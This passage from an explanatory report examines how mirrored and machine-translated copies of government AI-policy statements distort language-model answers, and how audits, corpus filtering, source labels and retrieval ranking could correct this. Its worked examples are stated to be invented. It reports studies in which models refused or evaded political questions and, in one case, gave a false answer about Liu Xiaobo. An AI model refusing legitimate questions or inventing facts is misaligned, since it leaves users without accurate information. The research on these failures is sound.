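| Date | Is it current, or correctly dated? | Framework 2.0 is the latest version |
| Attribution | Does the answer name the right speaker or body? | Yi Zeng's warning about extinction is the Chinese government's position |

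An answer with the wrong content cannot earn the other three marks, because it contains no correct claim whose strength or date the marker could check. Refusals and "I don't know" replies need their own category because they are less harmful than confident errors and often have different causes.

Language models can do much of the marking, but people have to check them. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), six leading models gave the European Union's Digital Markets Act scores from 0 to 28 for safety and security, while a model calibrated to the study's own marking scheme gave it 44. Amayuelas and colleagues had three models grade whether the same pairs of texts treated both sides equally, and the share that passed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% depending on the model.

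To deal with this, Lim and Röttger had people label 500 responses, tested six candidate judges on them and chose the one that agreed best with the labels. An auditor of AI positions should do the same for each of the four marks, because a judge that reliably detects a wrong date may still fail to detect that "in principle" has been left out.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An auditor tests one chatbot on 400 statements that 20 governments have made about AI, asking one question about each. The chatbot answers each question in English without search, in the government's own language without search, and in English with search. Two people mark all 1,200 answers.

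| Mark (invented results) | English, no search | Government's language, no search | English, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content right | 80% | 84% | 90% |
| Strength right | 58% | 68% | 77% |
| Date right | 49% | 51% | 80% |
| Attribution right | 62% | 66% | 73% |

The chatbot does well on content alone, but in English without search it gets the strength right for only 232 of the 400 statements. Search helps most with dates and much less with attribution, possibly because many of the pages it finds leave out the original speaker.

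Sampling error comes next. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of independent answers, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a share near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way with 100 answers and about five with 400. The 58% for strength could therefore plausibly be from 53% to 63%.

The formula requires independent answers, and repeated answers to the same question are not independent. Suppose the auditor had instead collected 400 answers by asking 40 questions in ten wordings each. If two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 400 answers carry as much information as 400 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 73, independent ones, and the margin would be between 11 and 12 points. Extra wordings make the result for each question more reliable, but they don't test any new facts. Errors may also cluster by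 government, so the five-point margin for 400 separate statements is a minimum.

Comparing two languages is more precise because both are tested on the same questions. For 64 statements, the chatbot gets the strength right only in the government's language, and for 24, only in English. The difference is 40 statements, or 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the chatbot does do worse in English.

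Another useful measure, from *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), is the share of claims a model gets right in English that it also gets right in another language. Here the chatbot got 232 claims right in English, and 208 of those (90%) were also right in the original language. It got 272 right in the original language, but only 208 of those (76%) were also right in English. For the other 64, it got the firmness of the statement right in the original language and wrong in English.

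If the auditor had relied on a model judge, the results would have needed correcting. Suppose human checks show that the judge flags 90% of the real errors in strength and wrongly flags 18% of the correct answers. It would then flag 48% of the English answers, when the true error rate is 42%. The formula given earlier for machine-translation detectors recovers the true rate: (0.482 − 0.18) / (0.90 − 0.18) = 0.42.

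The auditor has also compared the English copies of all 400 statements with the originals. The copies of 100 statements make the government sound firmer than it was, and the other 300 keep the original strength. The table divides the English answers given without search into these two groups.

| Answer (invented results) | Copies overstate: 100 statements | Copies accurate: 300 statements |
|---|---|---|
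| Strength right | 45 | 187 |
| Strength overstated | 40 | 45 |
| Strength understated, or content wrong | 15 | 68 |

When a statement's copies overstate it, the chatbot also overstates it 40% of the time, compared with 15% for other statements. The 25-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. But it is only a correlation, because the statements that copies overstate may also be more obscure or harder to understand, and either could cause the chatbot's errors.

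### Rival explanations

Five other causes could produce an error that resembles the effect of copies. Each calls for a different comparison.

| Rival explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The statement came after the training cutoff | Older and newer statements by the same government | Errors cluster after the cutoff, and answers match an earlier position |
| Refusal rules | Sensitive and less sensitive questions, about this government and others | The model refuses or evades only on the sensitive ones |
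| Later training by the developer | The base and finished versions of one open model | Only the finished version makes the error |
| Sparse data | Equally obscure statements with accurate copies | Errors are just as common there |
| Real ambiguity in the policy | The model's answer when the original text is in the prompt, and specialists' readings | The answer does not change, and specialists disagree too |

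**Training cutoff.** A model whose training data end in mid-2026 cannot have learned about Framework 3.0, published that September. If it describes version 2.0 as the latest, the cause is its cutoff rather than a misleading copy. Auditors can also check the dates of copies, because a page that appeared after the cutoff cannot have influenced an answer produced without search. The cutoff can be hard to establish. Hung had only estimates for two of the four models, and avoided the problem by asking about 2023 and earlier. Training data also contain less about the last months before a cutoff, because other sites have not yet had time to cite and repost new material.

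**Refusal rules.** Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and BaiChuan 60%, while no model from outside China refused more than 2.8%. Some of the answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. An auditor could easily mistake such an error for something the model had learned from a bad web page.

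Pan and Xu used several comparisons to separate the effects of censorship from those of training data. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as expected if Chinese training text caused refusals, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was also smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which was released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, refused only 10% of the time, though one early model is weak evidence. Pan and Xu caution that their evidence is observational. AI risk is probably a less sensitive subject in China than Liu Xiaobo, but the censorship rules for chatbots may not be.

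American models behave similarly. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that Meta's Oversight Board tested ten models. On average, they refused 34% of requests for political criticism in five countries that restrict speech and 14% in five freer ones. Two of the ten never refused, so comparing developers can help identify a refusal rule.

After pretraining, developers train a model to answer questions, avoid some subjects and sound balanced, which can introduce errors. For example, a model trained to be cautious may add "in principle" where a government did not. If the model is open, an auditor can give its base version the start of a sentence about the policy and read the continuation. If the same error appears, later training did not create it. The companies behind the leading closed models do not offer a base version, so an auditor can only compare models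 from different developers. An error that many of these models share suggests common training data, though it could also come from the question. Amayuelas and colleagues found similar language patterns in all 11 of their models, but noted that every model had received the same translated prompts.

The studies disagree about whether language or developer matters more. Pan and Xu found larger differences between developers than between languages, while Lim and Röttger found the opposite. Pan and Xu measured refusals on subjects that China censors, where the rules for developers matter most, whereas Lim and Röttger measured tone on a wider range of news. Answers to questions about AI policy could follow either pattern, so an audit needs models from both countries.

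**Sparse data.** A model that has read almost nothing about a policy may guess, and its guesses may follow a pattern. The vaccine test suggests that models fall back on American policy. If a model credits Kenya with a rule that exists only in the United States, a bad copy is probably not the cause. The guess may also follow a model's general idea of the country. *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) describes a design that can detect this. The content of a policy stays the same, and only the country that endorses it changes. An auditor could show a model one hedged paragraph, labelled as Chinese in some conversations and Canadian in others, and ask how firm the commitment is.

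The best evidence that a model isn't guessing is an error it would be unlikely to make on its own. For example, Webull's version of Xi's speech claims that countries already "jointly oppose" stretching the idea of national security in AI. Few models would produce that claim by guessing, though many might overstate a commitment. If a model repeats several such unusual errors from the same copy, it has probably learned from that copy or a related text.

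Some answers look wrong only because the original text is ambiguous and the answer key accepts just one reading. An auditor can check for this by putting the complete original in the prompt, so that the model no longer has to rely on what it learned from copies. If the model then corrects its answer, the error came from what it had learned or failed to learn. If it gives the same answer, it may have misread the text, or the text may support more than one reading. Two specialists who read the original without seeing the model's answer can help settle which. If they disagree, as specialists do over what Xi meant by 失控, the auditor should move the entry to the disputed ones and mark the answer again under the rule for those.

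## Correcting the distortions

When an auditor traces an error to bad copies, governments, corpus builders, developers and search systems can each correct a different part of the problem. Of the evidence below, only the material on Chinese disclosure and on translation concerns technology or AI policy. The experiments on filters, source labels and repetition used general web text, news or invented facts, so applying their results to AI policy is an inference.

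### At the source

A government can head off errors by publishing its own translation before anyone else does. TC260 did this for Framework 3.0, and Xinhua did it for Xi's speech within hours. Translating a short statement takes little work. But an official translation can be loose, as when the English version of Xi's speech lost the "equal weight" of development and safety.

A public glossary would make such slips easier to avoid and to spot. An entry for 安全 could list its senses and the English word for each. AGORA's English copy of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) includes the phrase "putting equal emphasis on development and security", so a faithful translation of the formula existed almost two years before the speech. But a glossary only helps translators who consult it, and an aggregator's software will use one only if its operator sets it up to.

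When a policy text has no official English version, careful translation by others is slow. CSET translated TC260's February 2024 document on generative AI in five weeks, but took about 19 months to translate two draft standards from April 2024. By then China had finalised both standards. A machine translation of the drafts could have been the only English version for more than a year.

The original also has to be reachable. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, requested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through home internet connections in 14 countries. More than half were inaccessible from abroad, and roughly 10% explicitly blocked foreign visitors. A crawler outside China would probably miss many of these sites and find only mirrors. Brussee links the blocking to officials' worries about foreigners collecting data and open-source intelligence, so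 some governments will not want to make their originals reachable. MERICS, the institute where Arcesati works, reports that Chinese authorities are also releasing less information, especially on technology policy.

Governments that want foreign readers should put the text directly in the page's HTML, because some sites load it with scripts that Common Crawl's crawler does not run. They should also name the issuing body, the date and the legal status in the first full sentence, as in "On July 3 the Ministry of Technology proposed, as non-binding guidance, that..." A mirror can drop a separate credit line without changing the text, but someone would have to edit that sentence to remove the ministry.

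Alternating Chinese and English paragraphs on one page makes a translation easy to check, but HPLT's quality scores depend partly on whether a document keeps to one language. Two linked pages, one per language, are probably safer.

### In the corpus

Near-duplicate removal reduces the excess weight that repeated texts get in a corpus, and it works on close copies. Oepen and colleagues report that the average share of unique text segments rose from 52% to 73% when HPLT began removing duplicates across whole languages instead of within each crawl. However, the method can make errors in content worse, because the software keeps one document from each group of copies and the basic method does not favour the accurate one.

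The settings of FineWeb2, Hugging Face's corpus for languages other than English, make this concrete. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, condense each document into 14 groups of eight numbers. Two documents count as near-duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. If *J* is the share of five-word sequences that the documents have in common, the chance of a match is

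P = 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴.

The probability of a match is 5% when *J* is 0.5, 56% at 0.7 and 92% at 0.8. If two versions of a 500-word statement differ only because one omits the words "in principle", they share 490 of their 500 distinct five-word sequences. *J* is then 0.98, and a match is practically certain. Deduplication removes one of the two versions, which may be the ministry's.

Some methods also delete source credits. Bergmanis and colleagues removed repeated lines from the training text of Tilde's model, including article references and the boilerplate at the top and bottom of pages, where a line such as "Source: Ministry of Technology" usually appears. In most languages, they also dropped any document in which more than half of the paragraphs largely repeated earlier text. Under that rule, if the software processed a summary of a speech first, it could then drop the full speech, including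 whatever the summary had left out.

FineWeb2 partly reverses the removal of duplicates by repeating some documents in training. Penedo and colleagues record how many copies each surviving document had and group documents by that number. They then check what percentage of each group their quality filters remove. Documents in the group with the lowest removal rate appear ten times, those in groups with a rate above the overall average appear once, and the rest fall in between.

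In French, the filters removed an above-average share of the documents with no copies and of those with the most copies. The pattern was similar in most of the languages the team checked. Penedo and colleagues' scheme therefore gives much more weight to moderately mirrored text, but no extra weight to mass-mirrored text. A machine translation with a few dozen mirrors might appear several times, while the ministry's own page, which nobody copied, appears once. An older scheme that they criticise would have been worse for this purpose, since it gave the highest weight to documents with more than 1,000 duplicates. Their scheme generally improved scores in the nine languages they tested, but on benchmarks of comprehension, reasoning and general knowledge, which don't test whether a model knows who said what.

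Filtering by a list of domains takes little effort and suits sites that only repost. Deleting the Pravda network loses no original reporting, because it has none. The method works less well for state media, because only about 12% of the state-media matches that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX were on known government or news sites. Deleting those sites would remove some 370,000 documents, probably the ones most likely to show where the text came from, and leave about 2.7 million copies elsewhere.

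Quality filters mainly judge form, so they do little to correct any of the three distortions, but developers have good reasons to use them. *Repetition over Diversity*, a German study from 2026, found that training several times on a small, strictly filtered set beat training once on a larger, more loosely filtered one. The filters looked for coherence, factual density and clear teaching, and a draft regulation may not score well on clear teaching. Smaller languages face an additional risk. *propella-1* (2026) compared six European languages in FineWeb2 and concluded that a single quality threshold may be too strict for some and too lenient for others. In Swahili, the language-identification cut-off that produced the best model removed almost 65% of the text labelled as Swahili. Much of that text was probably in other languages, but a genuine Swahili policy page with a low score would have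 been removed too.

Many languages have little policy text to protect. Penedo and colleagues found that in 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half of the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

Filtering out machine translations is a direct way to remove wrong content, but the filters have high error rates, and even a perfect one would discard good translations along with bad ones. In the AI policy dataset of Le and colleagues, 59 foreign-language documents had an English version, and 53 of those versions were machine translations. A perfect filter would therefore delete about 90% of the English versions.

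### State media as the official record

Xinhua is a propaganda outlet on many subjects, but it also published the official English text of Xi's speech, which is the best English evidence of what he said about AI. A developer who removes Xinhua from the training data to keep out propaganda also removes part of the record of China's position. The remaining sources would be foreign reporting, commentary and unlabelled copies, so the model would learn Beijing's views largely from other people's descriptions.

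Tilde's removal of whole topics from its Russian text shows how broad such cuts can be. If the deleted documents, about 5% of the total, were of average length, they held roughly four billion tokens, more than all the unique Macedonian text in the corpus. That may well have been a sensible choice for a company building a model for Baltic and Slavic languages during the war in Ukraine, but it is a bad one for anyone who wants the model to describe Russia's position on military AI.

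There is still a serious case for deleting state media from training data. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, a modest amount of scripted news made a model friendlier to the Chinese government, and nobody has shown that labeling the news "Xinhua" would have prevented this. Waight and colleagues also cite work suggesting that developers cannot easily remove the influence of particular texts after training without damaging the model.

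Attribution is on balance better than deletion because the same page can be good evidence for one question and poor evidence for another. A ministry's website is the best source on what the ministry has proposed, but the ministry has a stake in how well the proposal appears to be working. A model that knows who wrote the page can in principle handle both questions, while deleting the page prevents the model from using it for either. Deletion also affects some countries more than others. Where the press is free, independent reporters will have quoted the government at length, but in a small country with only a state news agency, the agency's reports may be nearly all there is.

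A reasonable rule is to delete sites that only repost texts, keep those of the issuing bodies and the main state agencies, and record the source of everything kept. How much that record helps depends on whether models can use it.

### Labelling sources in training

The idea predates the current worry about propaganda. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tagged training text with random strings that indicated whether it was useful. In later training, the models made more use of new text that carried the "useful" string.

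Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. They left it out for the last 10% because a model trained only on labelled text does worse on questions without a label. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the average score of one trained normally on 50% more text. The method added almost no computation, since most corpora already store the addresses.

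The labels also gave some control over answers. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site before general-knowledge questions, the model scored 7.3 percentage points higher on one test than with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Made-up addresses worked too, which is less reassuring because a spam site can choose an official-sounding name. Training with scrambled addresses was also effective, so the benefit seems to come mainly from grouping documents by source, and the label alone does not indicate which group is reliable.

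In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) ran the closest test to the problem of national positions. They trained models on English-language news labelled with its web address, country and continent, then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. They measured whether a model shifted towards the right answer when the country changed. All the models in the main comparison received the country with the question, so they differed only in their training labels.

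| Size of model | Shifted correctly, no labels in training | Shifted correctly, labels in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

The gains are small, and the larger model still failed on about three-quarters of the pairs. Most of the benefit came from the web address, and country and continent added little. When Mukherjee and colleagues left out a continent's news, the model predicted that continent's text less well, with or without labels, so source labels cannot make up for a country's documents that an earlier filter has deleted.

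*Beyond URLs* (2025) likewise reports that only detailed labels sped up training, so simply labelling text as "state media" or "other" may achieve little. Short prompts are another weak point, and people's questions to chatbots are often short. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial languages, models trained with labels were worse at working out a text's hidden structure from a short prompt and did better only with longer ones. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) cautions that most earlier studies used artificial data of this kind, whose labels describe the text far more completely than a web address can.

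Copied policy text poses a further difficulty because its web address identifies the site that published the copy, not the government that issued the statement. On a mirror of the imagined ministry's statement, the label would name the aggregator. Correcting the missing attribution requires a second label for the issuing body, and someone has to trace the text to supply it. A date label might help a model distinguish a current policy from a withdrawn one. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest testing dates but did not do so.

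### When a model answers

Developers can make a web-searching chatbot more reliable without retraining it. They can rank the issuing body's page first, then an official translation, then copies that name their source. They can also have the chatbot quote the original term, as in "safety/security (安全)", and state the date, the issuing body and whether the document is binding. Together these steps address all three distortions, and their main drawbacks are longer answers and extra searches.

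When the original is out of reach, as many Chinese government pages are from abroad, a well-labelled copy is the best substitute. AGORA's copy of the first framework names TC260, links to the official source and carries a warning that it is unofficial and may lack footnotes and tables. The copy is also useful for correcting an answer key. Under ethical risks, it describes AI "attempting to seize control from humans", so the entry on when an official Chinese body first named loss of control should start in September 2024, not 2025.

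Several copies of one claim can still outweigh a better source in the search results. Schuster and colleagues reduced this effect in one small model, Gemma-3-4B, through further training. They made two copies of the model and froze one as a teacher. Both read pairs of conflicting tables, and the trained copy also read versions in which one table appeared twice. Training minimised

L = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition),

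where *D* measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. The first term keeps the student close to the original model. The second, which counts four times as much, penalises it for changing its answer because a table appeared twice.

The training used 1,500 conflicts about 12 invented subjects, with newspapers and private individuals as sources. Schuster and colleagues then tested the trained model on 361 other subjects, with government agencies and social media users as sources, and added a prompt about credibility. When a government table competed with a repeated table that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 percentage points to 9.55. The model kept 21.5 points of its original 29.6-point preference for the government, or 72.5%. When the competitor was a repeated social media post, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

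This is the most direct remedy for a model giving sources the wrong weight when it answers, but the test was narrow. It used one model, English tables and a forced choice between two answers, and the copies were identical. Schuster and colleagues do not know whether the method carries over to realistic searches, where five machine translations would repeat a claim in five wordings. They also warn against deleting duplicates from search results without regard to source, and stress that no ranking of sources is right in every context. A preference for government sources helps establish what a government said but is harmful when judging whether it told the truth.

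Waight and colleagues point out that translating every question into English behind the scenes, so that Chinese and English users get the same answer, would hide the difference between the answers but leave the influence of state media in place.

### A developer with 1,000 documents

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1,000 documents about one small country's AI policy. The country's ministry wants developers to pause certain training "in principle". The developer wants to know which documents keep the words "in principle" and which name the ministry.

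| Group | Documents | Keep "in principle" | Name the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's originals | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Official English translations | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| State news agency reports in English | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| Near-identical mirrors of machine translations | 600 | 60 | 150 |
| Machine translations in differing words | 200 | 120 | 100 |
| Independent news and analysis in English | 100 | 60 | 90 |
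| Total | 1,000 | 310 | 440 |

Near-duplicate removal reduces the 600 mirrors to 40 and does not remove any other documents. The list of state sites covers the ministry and the news agency, and the list of mirror sites catches 400 of the mirrors. The quality filter removes 197 documents, including ten official ones that are short or full of tables. The translation filter checks only English text. It catches 90% of the machine translations but wrongly removes 30% of the human-written text.

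| Step, applied to the full 1,000 | Documents left | Official texts left (of 30) | Keep "in principle" | Name the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 30 | 31% | 44% |
| Remove near-duplicates | 440 | 30 | 58% | 68% |
| Delete state sites | 900 | 0 | 27% | 38% |
| Delete known mirror sites | 600 | 30 | 45% | 57% |
| Quality filter | 803 | 20 | 30% | 44% |
| Machine-translation filter | 226 | 27 | 51% | 73% |

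Deleting state sites does the most damage because it removes every official text and leaves documents that are less accurate and less well attributed than the full collection. The translation filter produces good percentages, but it removes 108 of the 120 differently worded translations that had kept the phrase "in principle", and 30 of the 100 independent articles. Applying both would leave 150 documents, none of them official.

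Removing near-duplicates is the best single step. But if the developer then followed FineWeb2's approach and it gave each of the 40 surviving mirrors a weight of six, they would count as 240 documents. The share with "in principle" would drop from 58% to 43%, undoing more than half of the improvement.

A better second step is to trace the copies. After near-duplicate removal, 130 machine translations still do not name the ministry. If the developer identifies the source of 104 of them and labels them, the share of documents that identify the ministry rises from 68% to 92%. Repeating each official text five times raises the share of training examples with "in principle" to 67%, and FineWeb2 repeats favoured documents well over five times.

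The labels don't correct any of the translations, and 186 of the 440 documents still lack the two words. A bilingual reader could check the 240 remaining machine translations against the originals and mark or remove the bad ones. At ten minutes each, this would take 40 hours for one country and 7,600 hours for 190 countries. A developer might reasonably reserve this check for countries with few documents, where each error matters more. The table describes only the training text, so the developer would still have to audit the finished model to see whether its answers had improved.

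### Who can do what

Governments have the easiest remedies. They can publish the complete text and its translation together, keep both accessible from abroad, and link press summaries to the full speech. When they withdraw a draft, they should leave the page up with a notice at the top, since deleting it leaves only the mirrors, which will not show that the draft was withdrawn.

Translators can't cover everything, so they should start with documents that have no official English translation and are likely to matter in negotiations. A short note on disputed terms, such as CSET's note on "safety", helps both readers and auditors. When time is short, a checked translation of the passages on risk may be more useful than a full translation a year later.

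Corpus builders should keep web addresses, dates and the number of copies with each document, and choose the most complete copy when they merge several. Penedo and colleagues released a version of FineWeb2 from before quality filtering, a practice that is valuable for policy text because it lets others recover documents that the filters removed.

Only developers of commercial models can test these remedies on the systems people use. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article by the *Nature* study's team, reports that the study's cross-country pattern also appears in GPT-5.5 and calls for more openness about training data. Publishing a whole corpus may be unrealistic for legal and commercial reasons, but a developer could let outside auditors submit the text of a speech and learn how many copies the corpus contains and which sites they came from.

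Users can ask the model for the issuing body, the date, the original wording of the key phrase and a link, then open the link. If it leads to an aggregator, a search for the original wording may find the government's page. An official who plans to rely on the answer in a negotiation should have someone who reads the language check that wording.
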